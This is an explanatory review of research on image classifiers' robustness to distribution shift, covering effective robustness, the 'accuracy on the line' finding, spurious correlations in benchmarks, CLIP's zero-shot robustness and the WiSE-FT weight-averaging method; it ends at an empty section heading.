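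Taori and colleagues then tested whether the number of images matters in itself. They trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not. This suggests that extra data helps when it differs from the data a model already has. The experiment used no dataset larger than ImageNet, though, so it can't rule out an effect that begins at much larger sizes.

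Treatments did better on two other kinds of natural shift. One test picks, for each video frame, the neighbouring frame on which the classifier does worst. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images with tiny changes computed to cause mistakes, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such video set and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50s, averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an untreated network would still have classified more of the worst frames correctly.

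The other exception is ImageNet-R. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Models with extra training data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. The claim that treatments do not help on natural shifts therefore holds much better for new photographs of the same objects than for drawings and sculptures.

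Anyone can make tests with artificial noise and blur from existing images, but Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on such corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked the natural shifts better than the average did, but models trained on those corruptions still gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that artificial blur predicts performance on naturally blurry photographs, which is compatible with these results because most new photographs differ from the old ones in ways other than blur.

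These results describe models available in 2020. CLIP, which came out a year later, lies far above the line.

### Training methods designed for new domains

The treatments in Taori and colleagues' collection mostly used a single training set. In another line of research, domain generalisation, researchers train a model on images from several labelled sources, or domains, and test it on a domain it has not seen. PACS, a common benchmark, has four domains, which are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A model might be trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth. In principle, learning which features stay useful across the training domains should help the model find features that also work in a new one.

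Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) built DomainBed, a common test suite with seven datasets and nine algorithms. They found that standard training on the pooled images, done carefully, matched the best results on all seven datasets. This literature calls standard training empirical risk minimisation because it just minimises the average loss on the training set. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

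Later results on PACS look similar. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies of 85.5% for standard training and 82.6% to 86.3% for ten specialised algorithms. Only two of the ten beat standard training, both by less than one percentage point.

Part of the difficulty is choosing an algorithm's settings, such as how long to train. In domain generalisation, the target domain is supposed to be unknown, so researchers should not choose settings in the natural way, by checking which work best on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A researcher who quietly tunes a new method on the target domain, but does not tune the standard one, will find an improvement that nobody can reproduce in practice.

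The DomainBed result may mean that the specialised algorithms don't work, or that they solve a problem these datasets do not contain. The straight line is evidence for the second reading.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the linear trend well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and compared each model's accuracy in distribution and under shift. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, which maps an accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that fraction of the area to its left. The probit has nearly the same effect as the logit.

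| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
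| Rendered household objects | Other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. In one experiment, models trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 lay on the same line as models trained on all of it.

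Existing theory had not predicted such a regular pattern. The usual guarantee is that a model's accuracies on the two distributions differ by no more than some distance between the distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on the original images could get anything from 60% upwards on the shifted images, and two models with the same original accuracy could differ widely on the shifted images.

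Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The features of an image are $y\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, and its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

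Now let the shift shrink the signal by a factor $\alpha$, change the noise by a factor $\gamma$ and push the class centres apart or together along some random direction $\Delta$ with strength $\beta$ (a plain number here, unrelated to the baseline above). Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

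The first term is a line with the same slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$ when the number of dimensions $d$ is large. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy in distribution would get about 82% under shift.

The argument assumes that $\Delta$ is unrelated to the weights. If the shift runs against the features that the classifiers rely on, the second term no longer vanishes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) works out one such case for linear classifiers. Accuracies stop falling on the line if a classifier puts non-negligible weight on irrelevant features and separates the classes by only a small margin, and the shift moves those features in the direction that lowers its accuracy.

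Miller and colleagues also found real cases where the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was weak. One was Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which models are trained to detect tumours in patches of tissue and then tested on patches from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Strongly distorting the training images reduced this spread but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. They suggest that the similarity of patches from the same slide may contribute, since many near-identical patches carry less information than their number implies.

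Another weak case was CIFAR-10 with artificial Gaussian noise, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, as the simple theory predicts. Results on camera-trap pictures also followed a line less closely when Miller and colleagues split the data differently.

Effective robustness depends on a line fitted to models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ by up to 45 points out of distribution, so there is no sensible expected value to subtract, and a model's distance from the fitted line mostly reflects the scatter.

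### Why spurious correlations should break the line

A model that relies on a spurious correlation should do better in distribution and worse elsewhere. The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by the grass or sand behind them. It makes fewer mistakes on typical photographs but tends to mistake a camel on grass for a cow.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. Such a model can score well on a test set from the same hospital but miss untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

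If relying on the background or the tube raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers accuracy under shift, a plot of one accuracy against the other for many models should slope downwards, at least in part. Miller and colleagues' plots almost all slope upwards, and some researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in real data. Three more recent papers offer other explanations. Experiments may leave out the models that would reveal the harm, test sets may preserve the spurious correlations, and averages may hide the images on which those correlations cause errors.

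### Inverse correlations that experiments can miss

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reexamined Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random pretraining seed, kept the features fixed and retrained the last layer of each network 100 times, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. Among the resulting 1,000 models, those that shared a pretrained network mostly had lower accuracy at the new hospital when their in-distribution accuracy was higher.

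In-distribution accuracy varied little between the models, so Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These models had a much wider range of accuracies. In their plots, accuracy at the new hospital rises and then falls as in-distribution accuracy increases.

They could also make the slope disappear by keeping only the models trained for ten passes through the data and plotting all ten pretrained networks together. The points then formed a nearly vertical band, with almost equal in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital. An earlier large study had reported the same vertical pattern and no inverse correlations. Fixing the training time removes most of the variation that shows the trade-off, and differences between pretrained networks hide the rest.

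Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy has a similar effect. A researcher who keeps only the version with the best in-distribution score, as benchmark guidelines often recommend, discards any version that scored slightly lower but was more accurate on other data. The researcher then can't tell from the remaining models whether accepting a lower in-distribution score could have improved accuracy on other data.

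Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods and recording every pass through the data. On Waterbirds, where the background of a training picture usually matches the type of bird, the best model in distribution was clearly not the best under shift. They also point to CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which classifiers do worse as their ordinary accuracy improves.

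A short calculation shows that nothing exotic is needed. Teney and colleagues consider linear regression with some features whose relation to the answer is stable and others whose relation changes under shift. If the change is large enough, adding one more of the unstable features to a model lowers its expected loss in distribution and raises it under shift:

$$L_{ID}(\text{with feature}) < L_{ID}(\text{without}), \qquad L_{OOD}(\text{with feature}) > L_{OOD}(\text{without})$$

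Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift determines how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are related. Under a mild shift, such as ImageNetV2, most useful features stay useful and the two remain linearly correlated. As the shift grows, more features become misleading, and the plot of one against the other can turn into a scatter or a downward slope. Under an extreme shift, hardly any model works. They call this ordering informal, and size is probably too simple a measure, since a large change in features that no model uses would do no harm.

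Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. Their clearest evidence comes from classifiers trained on fixed features, and from a dataset that Miller and colleagues had already listed as an exception. A hidden trade-off is also unlikely on CIFAR-10.2, where Miller and colleagues recorded every pass through the data and still found all the models on the line. But the work of Teney and colleagues undermines the recommendation to improve only in-distribution accuracy and expect accuracy under shift to follow, because developers who do this may be past the point where accuracy under shift starts to fall.

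### Benchmarks that preserve the spurious correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the problem lies in the test sets. A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations should favour a model that ignores them. If a model that uses every correlation in the training data also does best on the shifted test set, the benchmark cannot identify the more robust model. They call such a benchmark misspecified.

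They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, three of the same researchers describe one such condition in words: the correlation between the label and the features that do not cause it must reverse under shift, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

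"Far enough" can be a long way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program measures the shape of an animal and the colour of its background. Code cows as 1 and camels as −1. In training, each measurement equals this code plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. A classifier that uses only shape is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. A classifier that adds the two measurements is right with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92%. Under shift, let the background follow $\kappa$ times the code, so that $\kappa = 1$ means no change, $\kappa = 0$ means that the background carries no information and $\kappa = -1$ means that cows now stand on sand and camels on grass. The accuracy of the classifier that uses both becomes $\Phi((1+\kappa)/\sqrt{2})$:

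| Link between background and animal ($\kappa$) | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 50% |

The background can lose more than half of its link with the animal before ignoring it improves accuracy. A test set with $\kappa = 0.7$ contains a real shift in a spurious correlation, but the model that relies on the background is still more accurate both in distribution and under shift. Extra noise has the same effect as a weaker link, but in this example the variance of the background measurement would have to more than triple before ignoring the background improved accuracy.

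Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They examine image datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and find that most still show accuracy on the line. If they are right, the DomainBed result is weak evidence about whether specialised algorithms can handle spurious correlations, because relying on those correlations did not reduce the accuracy of standard training. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for real-world events that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic.

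Some evidence from other datasets fits this explanation. In ColoredMNIST, the colours of handwritten digits are correlated with their labels in training, but the correlation changes in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that standard training on 500 such images reached 69.0% under shift. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in every training domain, reached 72.0%, and the best specialised method reached 74.5%. On PACS, invariant risk minimisation was two points worse than standard training. The advantage on ColoredMNIST is modest, however. Scores varied by around two points between repeated runs, and the best specialised method was only 1.5 points ahead with 2,000 training images.

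Methods for predicting a model's accuracy under shift without labels fail in similar cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they failed on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation, but worked when the groups were the object categories of PACS.

Whether a test is "misspecified" depends on what it is used for. Camera-trap pictures from new sites are a useful test for a conservation team whether or not the results lie on a line. If the backgrounds at those sites still help identify animals, the team should want a model that uses them. The criticism applies when someone treats a good score on such a test as evidence that a model ignores spurious correlations.

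Salaudeen and colleagues' advice to choose benchmarks without a line also has a weakness. They prove that a good test of spurious correlations will have no line, but a dataset can lack a line without being a good test. The line was weak for CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, which Miller and colleagues traced to the statistical pattern of the noise. The line would also vanish on a test set so hard that every model performs at chance. A missing line is therefore a reason to examine a dataset more closely, but researchers still have to show which correlation has changed.

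### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can also mix images on which a spurious correlation helps with images on which it hurts. If there are more of the first kind, average accuracy will follow the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for the second kind.

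They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the same training images, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. For every model, they recorded its in-distribution accuracy and which of the shifted images it classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for the set $s$ of a given size $S$ on which the two accuracies are most negatively correlated across models:

$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\left(acc_{ID},\ acc_{OOD}^{\,s}\right) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

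Because trying every possible set would take far too long, the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to $S$.

Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse one. The largest subsets that reached it were:

| Dataset | Shifted test set | Images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
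| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | New hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | New hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | New location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. At the new camera-trap location, it was 0.89 over the full test set but −0.77 over 1,000 selected pictures. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the ones left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. PACS showed very little of this pattern.

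A method that searches for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the search itself could have produced the result. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks, the most important of which was to split the models into separate groups, choose the images with one group and measure the correlation with another. The negative correlation persisted in the new models, whereas it should have vanished if the selected images had only fitted the random mistakes of particular models.

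Models in the two groups might still make the same mistakes because they are built alike. When Salaudeen and colleagues assigned each family of networks entirely to one group, the correlation for the X-rays changed in strength but stayed negative. A rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot distort, gave the same result. The search also picked many of the same images when they ran it separately for different subset sizes.

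Simpler ways of selecting images did not reproduce the subsets' inverse pattern. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the original subsets are not just the most difficult images. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as judged by CLIP's features, did not produce the inverse pattern either.

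These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are a statistical accident. They are weaker evidence that spurious correlations are the cause, because Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images. Wrong or doubtful labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose an X-ray that shows disease is labeled disease-free. A weak model, predicting almost at random, would match the label about half the time, while a good model would detect the disease and be marked wrong. Better models would therefore reliably score worse on a collection of such images. The comparison with the most misclassified images does not rule this out, because nearly all models, including weak ones, get those images wrong.

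A description of the selected images that people can check would help to decide between these explanations. Salaudeen and colleagues had patient records for the X-rays and found that the selected images differed significantly from the rest in several ways, including sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a modest difference that leaves most of the selection unexplained. For the other image datasets, they asked AI models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. The answers were unreliable and included "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of everyday photographs. A stronger test would be to develop a description using half of the images and check whether it picks out an inverse subset in the other half.

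Some researchers hold that a correlation shouldn't count as spurious if it still helps on average under shift. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that, whatever the correlation is called, diagnoses can get worse for a particular group of patients while the average improves. It is less certain how common this problem is. In the abstract of their preprint, they say the positive correlation is "often" an effect of averaging, but in the conference version they say only that it can be.

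The inverse pattern also depends on the models' training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected images without further training, higher accuracy on the original in-distribution images again went with higher accuracy on the subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on either set of images. Both sets may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

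## Zero-shot models and the robustness gap

CLIP was the first model with consistently high effective robustness on natural shifts. But Radford and colleagues had changed the data, the labels, the training objective and how the model produces an answer all at once, so it was unclear which change had helped.

### Learning to match images with texts

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million training pairs by searching for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and all WordNet entries, from which ImageNet takes its class names.

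The first network trained for CLIP predicted each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes slowly, because people write very different captions for similar pictures. Predicting only which words occur, in any order, was three times as efficient. Matching each image to its whole text was four times as efficient again, and CLIP uses this method.

Each training step takes a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. The image network converts every image into a list of numbers $u_i$, the text network converts every text into a list $v_j$ of the same size, and both lists are scaled to length one. The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ then measures how similar image $i$ is to text $j$. Of the roughly one billion combinations in a batch, only 32,768 are real pairs. Training adjusts both networks to make the real pairs more similar and all the others less similar, by minimising

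$$L_{image} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

together with a matching loss for finding the right image for each text. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text for image $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.

### Turning class names into a classifier

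For zero-shot classification, the text network converts the phrase for each class $k$, such as "a photo of a beagle", into a list of numbers $w_k$. For a new image with features $u$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(u \cdot w_k/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(u \cdot w_m/\tau)}$$

This has the same form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier, but the weights come from the text network instead of labelled examples. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with the beagle phrase and 0.25 with the basset phrase. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed, turns the difference of 0.03 into 3, so the model assigns "beagle" about 20 times the probability of "basset" ($e^3 \approx 20$).

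Putting "a photo of a" before each class name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text features of 80 different phrases per class added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. An earlier zero-shot system reached 11.5%.

### Results on seven natural shifts

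Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts studied by Taori and colleagues: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the relevant classes, minus its accuracy under shift. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced this gap by up to 75% compared with standard ImageNet models.

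A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet has the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model, so the two are easy to compare. The ResNet figures below come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and the CLIP figures come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021).

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
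|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% |

The difference on ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that set was filtered for images that are hard for ResNets. The ObjectNet figure uses ImageNet's class names, and using ObjectNet's own names adds another 2.3 points. This small gain is possible because CLIP's classifier is made from words, while an ImageNet model is limited to its fixed 1,000 classes. To predict the class "person" in one of the video sets, for instance, researchers had to combine an ImageNet model's scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

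CLIP's lead is smaller when the other model is strong. Wang and colleagues also compared CLIP with a conventionally trained model of the same architecture, a mid-sized vision transformer. The conventional model was 17 points better on ImageNet and also better on four of the seven shifts, including ImageNetV2 and both video sets. CLIP was ahead by 27 points on ImageNet-R and by 10 on sketches, but by only 2 on ObjectNet. So CLIP had much higher effective robustness, but someone who only needed to classify photographs would often have done better with the conventional model.

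The advantage also depends on the kind of shift. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was on average 11.8 points worse than the corresponding ImageNet models on synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks. Its effective robustness was similar, so much of the difference reflects CLIP's lower accuracy to begin with. CLIP was especially easy to mislead by writing the name of a wrong class on the picture, because it responds to written words as well as objects.

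Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared CLIP models with other models on ImageNet pictures labelled with what makes them unusual. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, texture, shape and size. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on unusual backgrounds.

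### What happens after training on ImageNet

Radford and colleagues then trained a linear probe on CLIP's features with the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven distribution shifts fell slightly. The field had taken about three years to make a similar gain on ImageNet.

| Test set | Change after training on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
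| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 points |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 points |
| Two sets of video frames | no significant change |

The gain carried over only to ImageNetV2, which was built by following ImageNet's procedure. The losses on the other test sets were modest, yet the adapted model had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models. Most of the decline in effective robustness comes from the baseline, the accuracy expected of an ordinary model, which rises with ImageNet accuracy. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 64.4% for an ordinary model with 76.2% on ImageNet and 74.6% for one with 85.4%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 70.1%, 5.7 points above its prediction. The adapted model scored higher, at 75.9%, but this was only 1.3 points above its prediction, so it had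 lost most of its effective robustness.

Radford and colleagues trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class, and then on the full training set. Effective robustness shrank gradually as the number of images grew, and with the full set most of it was gone. The zero-shot classifier was also more robust than a classifier that reached the same ImageNet accuracy by training on a few ImageNet examples. This comparison is informative because the two classifiers have the same features and standard accuracy, and differ only in the source of their final weights.

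Radford and colleagues asked whether the same thing would happen in models other than CLIP and when the whole network was trained. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that it does. They fine-tuned image classifiers that had learned from large labelled collections and measured effective robustness after every pass through the new data. Effective robustness rose at first, then declined. On ImageNetV2 it had vanished by the end, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift both kept rising while effective robustness fell, just as they did for CLIP on ImageNetV2. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

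### Rival explanations

The adaptation experiment suggests that CLIP may have been robust because it had not trained on ImageNet. A model that has never seen a dataset's training images can't learn correlations peculiar to that dataset, although it can still use correlations that its own training data share with the test. But CLIP also learned from language, used an unusual training objective, and trained on a very large and varied collection of images. Radford and colleagues said their results did not show which of these factors mattered.

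In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the explanations by changing one factor at a time.

Fang et al. (2022) tested whether language supervision explains CLIP's robustness. They traced part of the ImageNet training set back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 images. On these images they trained a CLIP model with the texts and an ordinary classifier with the labels, using the same image network for both. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

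Fang and colleagues also tested whether language helps only at a much larger scale, since the CLIP model trained on these captions reached just 31.5% on ImageNet. They repeated the experiment starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. The dataset, YFCC-15M, consists of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They started from a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching distorted versions of the same picture, and then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. They used the text only to assign class labels, through a simple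 search.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Learning from full captions was therefore not necessary for this added robustness.

The training objective did not explain CLIP's effective robustness either. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Several image-only methods trained on ImageNet with similar losses had little or no effective robustness.

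Fang and colleagues also ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, including phrases padded with random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. They did no better than mixing random answers into a classifier's output. Such mixing shrinks the accuracy drop because random guessing is equally bad on every test set, but it doesn't make the classifier more useful.

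To rule out dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line. That left the make-up of the training data, and they concluded that it accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions allow training on varied images that nobody has labelled by hand.

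The later results of Tu and colleagues fit this. For individual visual factors, CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data followed different trends from those trained on LAION data, while models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend. Neither data source was better on every factor.

The case against language supervision as the cause of the robustness is strong, since the comparisons hold the images constant. It is less clear which property of the training data helps. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to greater diversity, but a model trained on YFCC also lacks the advantage on ImageNet test images that comes from training on ImageNet. Its accuracy on those images is therefore lower relative to its accuracy on other images, which alone could raise its effective robustness.

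Andreassen and colleagues provide some evidence that separates the two. They pretrained models on the usual ImageNet training set, the full ImageNet collection, or Google's JFT collection, then fine-tuned them all on the target dataset, CIFAR-10. Effective robustness peaked higher after pretraining on the larger and more varied collections. Avoiding the target dataset can't explain this difference, because every model was trained on it. The peak also rose with the fraction of JFT that they used, before levelling off, so the amount of pretraining data may matter more than the experiments with random fractions of ImageNet suggested.

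Not training on the target dataset also seems to matter. Andreassen and colleagues tested a classifier that had been trained on JFT without language supervision and never adapted to ImageNet. They matched its classes to ImageNet's by hand. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 equalled that of zero-shot CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. The two explanations are compatible, because broad pretraining can produce features that work on many kinds of images, and long training on one dataset can then make a model rely on whatever works best there.

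### Averaging the old and new weights

If fine-tuning necessarily exchanged robustness for accuracy, a developer would have to choose between the zero-shot model and the adapted one. Wortsman and colleagues found that a simple average of the two avoids most of this choice. Their method, WiSE-FT, first fine-tunes the model as usual. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, the final model uses

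$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run.

| Version of the best CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 73.3% | 88.9% | 77.2% |
| Linear classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 75.3% |
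| Whole network fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% | 65.4% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning the whole network reduced accuracy under shift more than training only a linear classifier did. The averaged model beat both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. Its accuracy dropped by 9.9 points under shift, compared with 2.9 for the zero-shot model, because its gain over the zero-shot model was larger on ImageNet than under shift.

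Finding the best $\alpha$ requires labelled images from the shifted distribution, but the choice made little difference here. The best single value for the five shifts gave 77.4%, half a point more than $\alpha = 0.5$.

Ordinary fine-tuning is more sensitive to its settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned with two learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. The resulting accuracies differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have no good reason to prefer the more robust version. Teney and colleagues found the same problem when researchers select models by in-distribution accuracy.

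WiSE-FT also beat plain fine-tuning on other shifts, by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on camera-trap pictures, about 2 on each of two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 on the two sets of video frames. It never lost more than 0.3 points on the original distribution. The gains were similar for other image-text models and for a transformer trained on JFT without contrastive learning from captions.

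Researchers only partly understand why this works. When only the linear classifier changes, averaging the weights amounts to averaging the two models' scores. The models make different mistakes, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet while the zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is better suited to the image. This argument doesn't apply when the whole network changes. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally produces a network that does no better than chance. Here, however, the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high everywhere along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues left explaining this as an open problem.

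### Fine-tuning newer models

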